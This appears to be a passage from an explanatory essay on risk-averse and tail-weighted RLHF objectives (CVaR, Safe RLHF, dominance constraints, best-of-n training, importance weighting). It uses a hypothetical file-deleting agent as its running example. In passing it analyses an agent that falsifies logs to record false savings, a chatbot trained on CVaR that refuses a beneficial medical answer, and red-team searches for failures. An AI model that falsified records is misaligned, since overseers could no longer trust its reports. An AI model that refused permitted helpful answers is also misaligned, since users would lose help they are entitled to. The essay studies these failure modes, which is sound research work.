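Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. Imagine all possible outcomes lined up from worst to best, and let *Q*(*u*) be the outcome that lies a fraction *u* of the way along, called a quantile. For a worst fraction *a*,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a Q(u)\,du$$

If *a* is 1, CVaR is the expected value. As *a* shrinks, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

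In 1,000 runs of the file-deleting agent, the worst 10% are the disaster and 99 ordinary runs. They average (−10,000 + 99)/100, or about −99, so the company rejects the agent in favour of the safe policy, which always scores 0. Now suppose a reward model has compressed the disaster's score to −10. The worst 10% then average (−10 + 99)/100, or +0.89, and the company accepts the agent. Other fractions give these results:

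| Worst fraction averaged | CVaR with the true loss of 10,000 | CVaR if the loss is scored as 10 | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected value) | −9.0 | +0.99 | 999 |
| 10% | −99 | +0.89 | 99 |
| 1% | −999 | −0.1 | 9 |
| 0.1% | −10,000 | −10 | 0 |

At a risk level of 1%, the company rejects the agent even with the compressed score. But it would also reject an agent that saved almost a minute per run on average and whose rare loss really was 10 minutes. A strict enough risk level can compensate for a compressed score, but it treats a catastrophe and a minor setback alike if they have the same score.

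CVaR belongs to a larger family called spectral risk measures, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply to the costs of a model's responses. If *Q_C*(*q*) is the cost at quantile *q*, now ordered from cheapest to costliest, a spectral risk measure is

$$\rho_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 Q_C(q)\,\phi(q)\,dq$$

The weights φ(*q*) are never negative, never decrease as *q* rises, and integrate to 1. A costlier quantile therefore never gets less weight than a cheaper one. With the settings used in that study, the weights affect a one-in-1,000 disaster as follows:

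| Weighting | φ(*q*) | Weight on the costliest 0.1%, relative to a plain average | Break-even loss for the file-deleting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| Linear | 2*q* | 2.0 | 499 |
| Power | 3*q*² | 3.0 | 333 |
| Exponential | 3*e*^(3*q*)/(*e*³ − 1) | 3.2 | 316 |
| CVaR, costliest 10% | 10 above *q* = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 10 | 99 |

Compressing the disaster's score from 10,000 to 10 divides its influence by 1,000. CVaR multiplies that influence by only ten, and none of these weightings could fully offset that reduction.

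### The worst 10% of what?

A risk-averse objective also has to specify which cases it ranks. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) ranks prompts and outputs together. At each step, the model completes a batch of prompts, an existing reward model scores the results, and training uses only the lowest-scoring share of the batch. Training starts with the whole batch and gradually reduces the share, because a model trained only on its failures early on may not learn what a good output looks like.

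Researchers trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to complete film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. After the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 with standard RLHF and −0.44 with the risk-averse method. For GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the scores were −1.51 and −1.11. Fluency fell slightly, with GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rising from 44.3 to 47.4. Some completions got their high scores by contradicting the prompt. For example, after an opening that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model wrote that the acting was fantastic.

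"Tail" in these results means the hardest prompts, whose final share of the batch ranged from 20% to 40% across the settings the researchers compared. The experiment shows that concentrating on bad cases can improve a model's behaviour on difficult prompts, but not how it affects a disaster that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats only the outputs as random. It calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a disaster gets extra weight only if the same prompt can also lead to better outcomes. If every prompt carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that the file-deleting agent destroys the files, the worst 10% of outputs average −99 for each prompt, as before. If instead one prompt in 1,000 always leads to disaster and the rest never do, that prompt scores −10,000 and the others +1,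 so the average over prompts is −9, the ordinary expected value. Taking the worst 10% across all prompts and outputs together gives −99 in both cases.

To train on CVaR, Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(X) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - X,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

A second network predicts the threshold η. Each output that scores below η lowers the objective in proportion to its shortfall. For the file-deleting agent, the best threshold is +1, so the objective is 1 − 10 × 0.001 × 10,001, or about −99.

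Their model takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. They trained it at five levels, from the worst 10% to the worst 90%. At levels in between, it performed about as well as models trained separately for each one. Most of their experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters.

Liu and colleagues also compared models trained at a single level of strictness, which shows that stricter training can lower scores nearer the average. On film reviews, a model trained on the worst 10% averaged 0.66 over its worst 20% of outputs and 0.79 over its worst 80%. A model trained on the worst 90% averaged 0.29 and 0.89. Strict training thus gained 0.37 in the tail and lost 0.10 nearer the average, although the scores had standard deviations of about 0.25. On a safety task, strict training scored higher on both measures, with 8.48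 against 5.57 in the tail and 9.14 against 8.74 nearer the average.

The researchers know of no generally accepted way to choose the risk level. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose a lax level. They recommend that developers of medical, legal and emergency systems restrict users to a tested range of levels.

In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues use "risk" to mean the trained model's drift from the reference model rather than harm to users. Their version of DPO applies CVaR and a similar measure to the next token, the word fragment that a model writes next, and penalises drift at any step of a response to preserve abilities the model already had. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, one version won 53.5% of its comparisons and ordinary DPO won 51.1%, each with an uncertainty of just under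 two points. Zhang and colleagues write that the method "may not be fully effective" for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, and suggest building risk awareness into a system with a separate cost model.

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) add risk to Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no rival can beat on average. They mainly treat the opponent's output as random, though the framework can also treat prompts, the model's own outputs or groups of annotators that way. They replace an output's average chance of winning with a risk measure, so an output that loses to some opponents scores lower than one with the same average that does equally well against all of them. They report better safety results, including on categories of harm kept out of training, with no significant drop in how often evaluators preferred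 the model.

Severity has no more influence than in ordinary Nash learning, no matter how cautious the risk measure is, because the payoffs are still win probabilities. Risk aversion over outcomes also doesn't help if the outcomes are wins and losses. In every 1,000 comparisons, the file-deleting agent wins 99 of the worst 100, so it still looks far better than the safe policy.

Treating annotator groups as random has a similar limit. In the Pell Grant example, each answer has a win rate of 0 in the group it serves worse, so concentrating on that group can't show which students have more at stake.

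### Limits on average harm

A separate safety constraint avoids putting helpfulness and harm on one scale. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge the two qualities independently. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer might be judged more helpful and a refusal more harmless. The workers also marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

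The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a cost model on the harmlessness labels. If *y*_w is the more harmful response in a pair, *y*_l the less harmful one, and *s* is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, the cost model *C* minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

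The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two set the zero point of the scale, with unsafe responses above it and safe ones below. Pairwise labels lack this information, since the better of two answers may still be unacceptable. But the extra terms saturate as the first does, so they barely distinguish a cost of 10 from one of 10,000.

Dai and colleagues first write the goal as maximising reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average cost over prompts and outputs instead:

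$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

A larger *d* makes the limit stricter. During training, a multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts against reward. It rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it.

With accurate costs, this limit would stop the file-deleting agent. If *d* is 0, an ordinary run costs −1, and the disaster costs 10,000, the average cost is about +9. If the cost model assigns the disaster a cost of only 10, the average is −0.99 and the agent passes. A limit on average cost therefore depends on the sizes of costs as much as expected value does.

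Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this kind of offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its responses are unsafe. They replace each cost with max(*C*, 0), which stops very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if no response is unsafe.

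This constraint works much better with labels that no longer record how severe a harm is. The file-deleting agent violates it whether the cost model assigns the disaster a cost of 10 or 10,000, because any cost above zero is a violation. The drawback is that the constraint forbids mild harms as strictly as severe ones. If raters marked a rare two-minute delay as unsafe, the constraint would rule out an agent that caused one, even if the agent saved time on average.

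A language model gives almost any output some probability, so training can reduce the rectified cost but rarely eliminate it. How strongly training discourages an unsafe output then depends on λ and, once again, on the size of the output's cost. Peng and colleagues still found a benefit when they started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with an average limit did not make the model safer, but training with rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

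Other variants change different parts of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit. The guarantee accounts for sampling error but not for a cost model that underestimates disasters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text.

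### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on average cost with a comparison of two cost distributions. The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that one policy's costs are no higher than another's at any quantile. If a policy meets this condition, its cost is at least as low as the other policy's under every spectral risk measure, so the developer doesn't have to choose one.

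Many pairs of policies don't satisfy the relation in either direction, because each is cheaper at some quantiles. The researchers therefore add up the gaps where the new policy is cheaper than the reference policy, and require the total to reach a minimum κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\mathrm{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights *w*(*q*) can be uniform, or follow CVaR or one of the other measures.

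The total leaves out any quantiles where the new policy has the higher cost. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, while the new one has a cost of −10.2 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 10,000 in the remaining case. With CVaR weights on the highest-cost 10% and κ = 10, the gaps add up to 10.1, so the new policy passes. Yet its highest-cost 10% average about +90, much worse than the reference policy's 0. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which guarantees an improvement of κ only after subtracting the total by which the new policy's cost is higher. Chittepu and colleagues say that the subtracted amount typically approaches zero late in training.

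The size of an extreme cost can also drop out of the training update. The exact formula for how a quantile responds to a change in the policy divides by the density of costs at that quantile. Costs are sparse in the tail, so this division would give extreme quantiles more weight. The training update omits this division because the density is unknown. An output's contribution then depends on which of the chosen quantiles its cost falls under. Two outputs above the highest quantile are treated the same, even if one has a cost of 20 and the other 20 million.

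For the experiments, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, first on example answers and then with their method or Safe RLHF. The reward and cost models learned from the dataset presented in *BeaverTails* (2023), which has separate pairwise labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. They repeated each training run three times. The cost model judged which responses to the dataset's test prompts were safe. For prompts outside the dataset they used HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests for harmful content, and had GPT-4o-mini choose the less harmful of two responses:

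| Training | Safe responses on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Tied | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 55% | | | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | |
| Dominance, uniform weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Dominance, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Dominance, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
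| Dominance, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Dominance, one quantile (90th percentile) | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights (costliest 10%) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |

The Wang weights come from insurance pricing. With CVaR weighting, 3% of responses were unsafe, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, CVaR weighting led by less than four points, which could be due to chance because its win and loss rates had standard deviations of about seven points across the three runs. Power and exponential weights had clearer leads there, of 8 to 10 points.

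Concentrating on the tail also reduced the average improvement. Measured from the starting model, the model with CVaR weights lowered average cost about 91% as much as Safe RLHF did. In the highest-cost tenth, however, Safe RLHF achieved only about 60% of the CVaR model's improvement. The trained reward model also scored the CVaR model's responses as less helpful than Safe RLHF's, but it scored the power and exponential versions about equal to Safe RLHF.

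This is good evidence that tail weighting can change which responses a model gives, but weak evidence about catastrophes. The 97% comes from the same cost model that guided the training, which learned from pairwise labels. If that model scored a lethal answer and a rude one similarly, the tail weights would treat them similarly too. The drop from 7% to 3% also concerns failures far more common than one in 1,000.

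Rarer failures seldom appear in a training batch. If each update uses 64 outputs, a one-in-1,000 disaster appears in about 6% of batches. In the other 94%, even the worst tenth of outputs is ordinary, so those updates do not discourage the risky behaviour.

### Where caution and expected value disagree

Risk aversion gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so it doesn't recover the expected value that pairwise labels lose. Suppose the company knows that the file-deleting agent's rare loss is exactly 500 minutes. The agent saves 0.499 minutes per run on average, but its worst 10% of runs average a loss of about 4 minutes, so a company that judges it by CVaR rejects it. Over a million independent runs, the agent would save about 499,000 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 16,000, so rejecting it based on the CVaR of a single run means giving up a nearly certain gain.

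Caution is easier to justify when losses don't average out. A company that goes bankrupt after one disaster never collects the savings from later runs, and people harmed by a bad answer aren't compensated by the convenience others get. Disasters can also happen together if many copies of an agent share the same fault. In these cases a developer may want to count the tail more heavily even with perfect measurements, but that is a value judgment, which the developer makes when choosing CVaR's risk level.

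The same caution can make a chatbot less helpful. Suppose an answer about a medicine is worth +1 to 95% of the people who ask and −2 to the other 5%, whom it confuses. Its average value is +0.85, but the worst 10% of cases average −0.5. A refusal is worth 0 to everyone, so a chatbot trained on CVaR would refuse.

Like the risk-averse reward models described earlier, CVaR undervalues rare excellent outcomes the most. The policy that checks the backups averages +9, but its CVaR is −1 for every worst fraction up to 99.9%, so the company would drop the checks. Making the rare success a thousand times more valuable wouldn't change this CVaR or the policy's win rate.

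A separate cost model can avoid this if it measures only harm. The backup checks destroy nothing, so they would pass a limit on destructive actions, and the developer could still judge their benefits by expected value. Safe RLHF allows this combination because it limits the cost while training the policy to maximise average reward. The combination works only if the reward model's score for the rare success reflects how valuable it is.

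### Training for the best of several attempts

The opposite correction gives extra weight to the best outcomes. It suits tasks where someone can generate several outputs and keep one, as with stories, proofs or program designs. If *Q*(*u*) again runs from the worst outcome to the best, the expected value of the best of *n* independent attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)\big] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

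For three attempts, the weight is 3*u*², the same as the power weighting above but applied to value instead of cost. For 16 attempts, the best 0.1% of outcomes gets 15.9 times the weight it has in a plain average.

Suppose a remarkable story scores 10, a competent one 1 and a weak one 0. A policy that writes a remarkable story one time in 20 and a weak one otherwise averages 0.5, so ordinary training would favour a policy that always writes a competent story. But the best of 20 attempts averages 6.4 for the first policy and 1 for the second. To train for the best result, a developer can credit each attempt with the amount by which it raises the best score in its group. A weak story then gets no credit but no penalty either, so the policy can experiment.

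On tasks with only success or failure, the objective is the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate. A small increase in *p* raises this chance by about *n*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) times that increase. For 16 attempts, the multiplier is about 14 on a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and about 0.0005 on one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. A user who takes only the first answer would benefit more if the model became reliable on the problems it now solves half the time.

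In the results described earlier from *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) and Karouzos and colleagues (2026), the model that did best on its first attempt could fall behind when each model had many attempts. Neither comparison trained a model to maximise its best attempt, so the findings show a need for that objective but not whether it works.

The objective is dangerous when attempts have consequences before anyone can choose between them. The best of 16 runs by the file-deleting agent is almost always worth +1, because a disaster affects the result only if it happens in all 16. But a single disaster would destroy the files. The agent would have to make its attempts in a copy of the system, where the company could discard the failures.

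Choosing the best attempt also requires a reliable judge, and standard reward models may not be reliable for creative writing. Rewarding the best attempt increases the incentive to exaggerate scores, too. The policy that alters the logs to record false savings has the same distribution of recorded rewards as the policy that checks the backups. With 16 attempts, both have an expected best score of about +158, so this objective would reward false savings as much as real ones.

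### Searching for rare failures

Whatever objective a developer chooses, training can't correct a failure that never appears. Dai and colleagues addressed this by running their whole process in three rounds. The model learned to handle most of the safety prompts they had collected, so from the second round researchers attacked the model themselves and added prompts that had exposed new weaknesses. Crowdworkers compared the responses, and the team retrained the reward and cost models before training the policy again.

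Such a search changes how often dangerous situations appear in the data. To estimate how a policy would do in ordinary use, the developer has to correct for this with importance weights. If a situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) in the training data, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[f(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

Chaudhary and colleagues' gradient formula for CVaR includes a weight of this kind for each episode. A developer who uses it also has to weight the cases when finding the worst 10%, because the worst 10% of a deliberately difficult sample differs from the worst 10% of ordinary use.

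Suppose the company can recognise the situations in which the agent would destroy the files, and builds a dataset where those situations make up half the runs instead of one in 1,000. Each dangerous run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each ordinary run a weight of 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. The weighted average is ½ × 0.002 × (−10,000) + ½ × 1.998 × 1, or about −9, the correct expected value.

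The enriched dataset makes the estimate more precise. With 64 ordinary runs, the estimated average has a standard error of about 40 minutes, far larger than the 9-minute loss the company is trying to detect. With 64 runs from the enriched dataset, the standard error is about 1.4 minutes. Nearly every batch also contains dozens of dangerous runs, which addresses the problem of batches with no disasters.

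Without the weights, the enriched data would make the agent far too cautious. The average would be about −5,000, and the company would reject any agent whose loss in the dangerous situation exceeded one minute. Some developers may accept that bias when they care more about preventing a failure than about the benefits lost by avoiding it. Safe RLHF, for instance, applies its average limit to whatever prompts the team has assembled, so adding successful attacks makes the limit stricter than it would be in ordinary use.

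Importance weights require an estimate of how often the dangerous situation really occurs. If the company believes it happens once in 10,000 runs when the true rate is one in 1,000, the weighted average rises from −9 to about 0, and the agent looks no worse than the safe policy. An error of that size is plausible, since OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Prompts invented by human attackers are even harder to weight, because no one knows how often ordinary users would write them.

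For pairwise labels, weights that correct for the enrichment also bring back the undercounting of disasters. The file-deleting agent wins only half its comparisons with the safe policy in the enriched dataset, but after weighting it wins 99.9% again. To make the comparisons favour the safe policy for the right reason, the company would have to multiply each disaster's weight by its severity, which is 10,000 times that of an ordinary run.
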